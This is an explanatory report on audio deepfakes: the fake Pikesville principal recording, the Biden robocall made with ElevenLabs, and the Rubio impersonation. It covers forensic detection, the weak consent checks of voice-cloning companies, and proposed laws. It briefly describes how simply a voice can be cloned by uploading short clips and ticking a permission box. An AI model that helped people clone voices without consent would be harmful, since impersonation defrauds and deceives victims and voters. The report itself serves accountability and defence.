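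No jury weighed this evidence, because Darien entered an Alford plea on 28 April 2025 to one count of disturbing school operations. He accepted that prosecutors could prove their case but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail and said it was clear that Eiswert had not made the recording. Darien's 20-year federal prison sentence, which WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026) reported in November 2026, was for separate crimes. Eiswert settled his lawsuit against the school system in 2025 on undisclosed terms. A former assistant principal mentioned in the recording sued the school system and Darien in June 2026, and Berman describes that case as pending.

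### Several experts, and a source

In his January 2024 interview, Farid said that before anyone decided whether the clip was real, investigators should get separate analyses from several experts. They should also find out who made the recording, when and where, and who gave it to the site that first posted it. If they found edits, they should ask for an explanation.

The case supports both requests, but the second mattered more. Consulting several experts was useful mainly because they disagreed. A school that hired only Pindrop would have received a detailed report that the voice was not AI-generated (97% confidence) and that it matched the principal's (about 99% likelihood). But more experts could not settle the disagreement, because they were all working from the sound alone. Detectives made progress by asking Google about the account that sent the email, which led them to an internet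 address registered to one of Darien's relatives and to Darien's own phone number.

Grigoras worked from copies posted online and recommended obtaining the original file, but Berman writes that nobody did. Websites often compress uploaded audio, so the original might have preserved traces that the copies had lost.

This kind of investigation is slow. In January 2024, Farid worried that every disputed clip would come to take three days to resolve. In this case, the police took more than three months to say publicly that the recording was fake, and by then the principal, Eiswert, had lost his post. Farid was annoyed with the news organisations that had published the story without checking the audio. He also warned that guilty people would start to claim that genuine recordings were AI, and in the first week Eiswert's true denial sounded no different from such a claim.

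Farid told the Senate that the only method that works today for large numbers of recordings is to attach content credentials when someone creates a file. Credentials would help someone prove that a recording is genuine. They would have done little for Eiswert, because most real recordings have none, so their absence from the Pikesville clip would not have proved it was fake.

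## The fake Biden robocall and the safeguards of voice-cloning companies

Five days after someone emailed the Pikesville recording to teachers, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Investigators soon identified the person who ordered the call and the company whose software generated the voice. The case is therefore a good test of Farid's complaint that voice-cloning companies do too little to prevent harm.

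### The call and its consequences

The calls went out on the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. The voice used one of Biden's favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, reconstructs the events from emails, subpoenas and an interview. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January. The magician used ElevenLabs' website to generate the voice and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The next evening a company called Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls through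 the equipment of its sister company, Life Corp., and Lingo Telecom put at least some of them onto the telephone network. Kramer had chosen a false caller ID, the number of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID. The law it applied does not depend on a call's content, so Kramer could have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo had agreed in August to pay $1 million in a settlement, half of what the FCC first sought, according to WBUR (2024).

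Kramer admitted ordering the call and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. The Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reported that his lawyers had argued the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not approved it. They also pointed out that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary.

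The League of Women Voters and three voters sued Kramer, who lost because he never appeared in court. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from running similar robocalls anywhere in the country. In December, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer had told reporters he would not pay and that he had also refused to pay the FCC's fine. According to the League, the three companies that helped deliver the calls settled with the voters. ElevenLabs was not a defendant, and the FCC penalized only Kramer and Lingo.

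### Tracing the voice to ElevenLabs

Pindrop, the detection company that later misjudged the Pikesville recording, published its analysis four days after the call. According to *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024), the company removed silence and noise from a 39-second copy, reduced the sound to telephone quality and split it into 155 quarter-second segments. Its detector scored each segment from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (real). The score dropped below 0.3 after two seconds and stayed there.

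To find out which software had made the voice, Pindrop computed what it calls a "fakeprint", a list of numbers that represents the traces the software leaves, much as a speaker embedding represents a speaker's voice. Pindrop compared it with fakeprints from 122 text-to-speech systems and found a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs or from a system with similar components.

Pindrop then ran the audio through ElevenLabs' own detector, which gave an 84% probability that ElevenLabs had generated it. That result depended on how Pindrop had prepared the file. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* that the same detector gave 2% when Bloomberg tested the recording it had received from the state's attorney general, and 84% when it tested Pindrop's cleaned copy.

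In the 2023 Berkeley tests, this detector had made no mistakes on ElevenLabs clips with added noise and compression, so telephone audio was evidently harder for it. A voter who recorded the call and checked it with ElevenLabs' tool might well have concluded that the company was not involved.

Farid at first doubted Pindrop's conclusion, telling WIRED that the quality seemed too poor for ElevenLabs, but his team's own model then gave the same result as Pindrop's analysis. A poor recording or a careless user can make good software sound bad, so even an expert can misjudge a clip by ear.

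The best confirmation that Pindrop was right this time came from the magician, who told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs. Pindrop's collection already included examples from that generator, an advantage it may have lacked in the Pikesville case.

### What ElevenLabs allowed and how it responded

ElevenLabs had rules against this kind of use. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said the company would remove audio that impersonated people without permission. It allowed clones of public figures if listeners could clearly tell the clip was a parody. Users also had to pay for cloning by credit card, which gave the company some way to identify them.

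Within a week of the call, ElevenLabs had traced the audio to its creator and suspended that person's account, an unnamed source told Bloomberg. The company would not comment on the incident but said it took misuse "extremely seriously". Murphy and colleagues could not find out whether ElevenLabs had given the user's payment details to the authorities.

All of this happened after voters had heard the message. Removing a clip from social media may limit the damage, but a phone call can't be removed after it ends.

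Staniszewski also made the companies' main argument, that nearly everyone uses the software legitimately. "Ninety-nine percent of use cases we are seeing are in a positive realm," he said shortly before the suspension. He gave no data, but the claim is plausible, since people clone voices for audiobooks, podcasts and advertisements. Even if it is true, the other 1% could do a great deal of harm. ElevenLabs had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If 1% of it was harmful, that came to more than a year of speech, enough for about 800,000 messages as long as the Biden call. This only illustrates the scale, because Staniszewski was describing kinds of use, not hours of audio. At the time, five of the company's 40 employees handled content moderation.

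### "Essentially no guardrails"

Farid criticizes companies for selling voice cloning with "essentially no guardrails" even though the harm was predictable. ElevenLabs evidently did foresee that some customers would impersonate people, since it wrote rules against impersonation, employed moderators and built a detector. These precautions make "essentially no guardrails" an exaggeration in its case, but none of them confirmed, before the software cloned a voice, that the speaker had agreed.

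He made this point more precisely after another impersonation. In mid-June 2025 someone created an account on the messaging app Signal under the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable described by Fortune (2025), the impostor tried to contact at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor, and left some of them AI-generated voice messages. In The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*, Farid said that 15 to 20 seconds of Rubio's speech would be enough to clone his voice. The user uploads it to one of many services, clicks a button that says "I have permission to use this person's voice", and types the message. Farid was explaining how easily anyone could do this and did not name the service the impostor used.

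Outside investigations support Farid on consent. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, examined Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Most of the products had no technical means of checking permission and relied on the user's word, and most of the companies did little to find out who their customers were. The news outlet Proof had reached a similar conclusion about eight services in 2024.

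The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six voice-cloning tools only months after the fake Biden robocall. Its report, *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), found that the tools produced convincing clones of politicians' voices in 80% of attempts. ElevenLabs was one of the six, but the average does not show how well any single company did.

In Farid's own listening study, ElevenLabs' software cloned the speakers' voices from existing recordings and did not need the speakers to be present. The researchers may have faced fewer checks than ordinary customers, however, because the company had given them access.

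Consumer Reports and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both campaign for stricter rules, which could bias their work. But anyone can verify their central finding by opening an account and seeing whether the service requires more than ticking a box. The age of the tests is a greater weakness, because companies may have changed their checks since then.

### Senator Hassan's questions

In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, citing the study by Farid and his colleagues and the investigations by Proof and Consumer Reports. In the letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how many users the company had banned for scams and when it reported them to the police. She also asked how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had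 caught before the clone was made, how many it had caught only afterwards, and how often users got past its block on certain public figures' voices.

Those figures would do much to settle the dispute between Farid and the companies. ElevenLabs replied in a statement, quoted in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including a block on cloning celebrities and public figures, and that both software and people looked for violations. Axios quoted no figures from the statement. The other three companies did not immediately respond. Axios noted that nobody had accused any of the four of wrongdoing.

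If the block works, it improves on the rules of January 2024 and would stop most users from cloning Biden or Rubio. It does not protect the families in Farid's warnings, because a company can check uploads against a list of famous voices, but that list will not include private individuals such as a 15-year-old from Arizona.

Hassan's letter describes a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The conviction shows that the fraud was real, but, as in Farid's early cases, the evidence for cloned voices is what the victims heard, in one case "my son's voice full of terror". The letter also places the $35 million bank fraud of 2020 in Hong Kong, while Farid's testimony placed it in the United Arab Emirates.

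In November 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan told Marketplace that the private sector had "a spotty record" on scams (*Sen. Maggie Hassan on financial scams*, 2026). In the interview she discussed banks and social media platforms but not the companies that sell voice cloning.

### Checking consent and marking the audio

Instead of relying on a ticked box, a service could record the speaker reading a new script live and compare that voice with the uploaded clips. Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee that many services skipped even this basic precaution. It would have stopped the magician, who could not have asked Biden to read a script. A more determined user might clone the voice on a service without this check and have the clone read the script, so the check would also need to recognise synthetic speech.

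Live checks make voice cloning harder for some legitimate users. Jennifer Wexton, the congresswoman whose cloned voice Farid praised, had already lost full use of her own. Someone in her position might be unable to read the script in her former voice, so a service would need another way to confirm her consent.

Farid also wants companies to mark the audio they generate. A watermark is a faint pattern that the software adds to the sound and that a matching program can later look for. Finding a known pattern is easier than detecting a fake without one. If the watermark had included an account number, ElevenLabs could have identified the magician's account without waiting for Pindrop. But the watermark would have to survive a telephone line, and a person answering the phone could not hear it. To warn that person, the phone company would have to check calls for the watermarks of every cloning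 service. A call without a watermark could still be fake, since a criminal could use software that adds none.

Farid also recommends content credentials, but they do not reach a person who answers a phone call, because the call transmits only the sound. They could help a journalist who has been sent an audio file, provided that nobody has removed them.

### Knowing the customer

Banks must verify who their customers are, and Farid would apply the same rule to voice-cloning companies. The rule would make offenders easier to find and might deter people who rely on being anonymous, but it would not prevent a first offence. ElevenLabs' credit card requirement was a weak version of it, because a card may be stolen. Even a stronger identity check on the magician might not have deterred him or Kramer, since Kramer spoke openly about the call once it became public and said he had done it as a good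 deed.

Farid cautions that abusers will move to whichever service is least careful. That would have been easy in 2025, when Consumer Reports found that four of six companies had not taken basic steps to prevent misuse. Some criminals may not need a commercial service. In September 2025 the security firm NCC Group reported that people with limited money and technical skill could obtain the tools for cloning a voice in real time.

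Safeguards at the well-known companies would still be worth having. The Biden clone cost $150 and took little more than an hour to make. Someone looking for a quick, cheap clone may give up when the obvious service refuses, though an organised gang that makes its living from fraud probably won't.

### Making companies pay for harm

Farid proposes liability for companies that won't adopt safeguards voluntarily. If victims could sue a company for harm it should have foreseen, the company would have a financial reason to check that speakers had consented before it cloned their voices. The New Hampshire case offers some support for this, since all three companies settled, while Kramer ignored the lawsuit and has refused to pay. A business with assets and a reputation to protect has more reason to respond to a court than a defiant individual does.

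The objection is that a toolmaker should not be held responsible for every crime a customer commits with its product, especially when the customer has broken its rules. Much then depends on whether the company neglected a cheap and effective precaution. Two companies passed Consumer Reports' test, which suggests that checking consent was at least practical.

Farid also wants Congress to reform Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that generally protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Reform would matter most for the social media platforms that spread fakes. Section 230 less clearly protects a cloning company, because the user supplies the words but the company's software produces the speech.

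Congress has moved slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised AI replicas, in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). Another bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would allow up to three years in prison for anyone who uses a digital impersonation to defraud people of money, documents or anything else of value. It would also cover crimes committed from abroad and set up a working group on preventing and tracing such fraud, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. The offence is aimed at the person who commits the fraud, not the company that sold the software. It might not have covered Kramer either, because he tried to influence how people voted and did not ask them for money.
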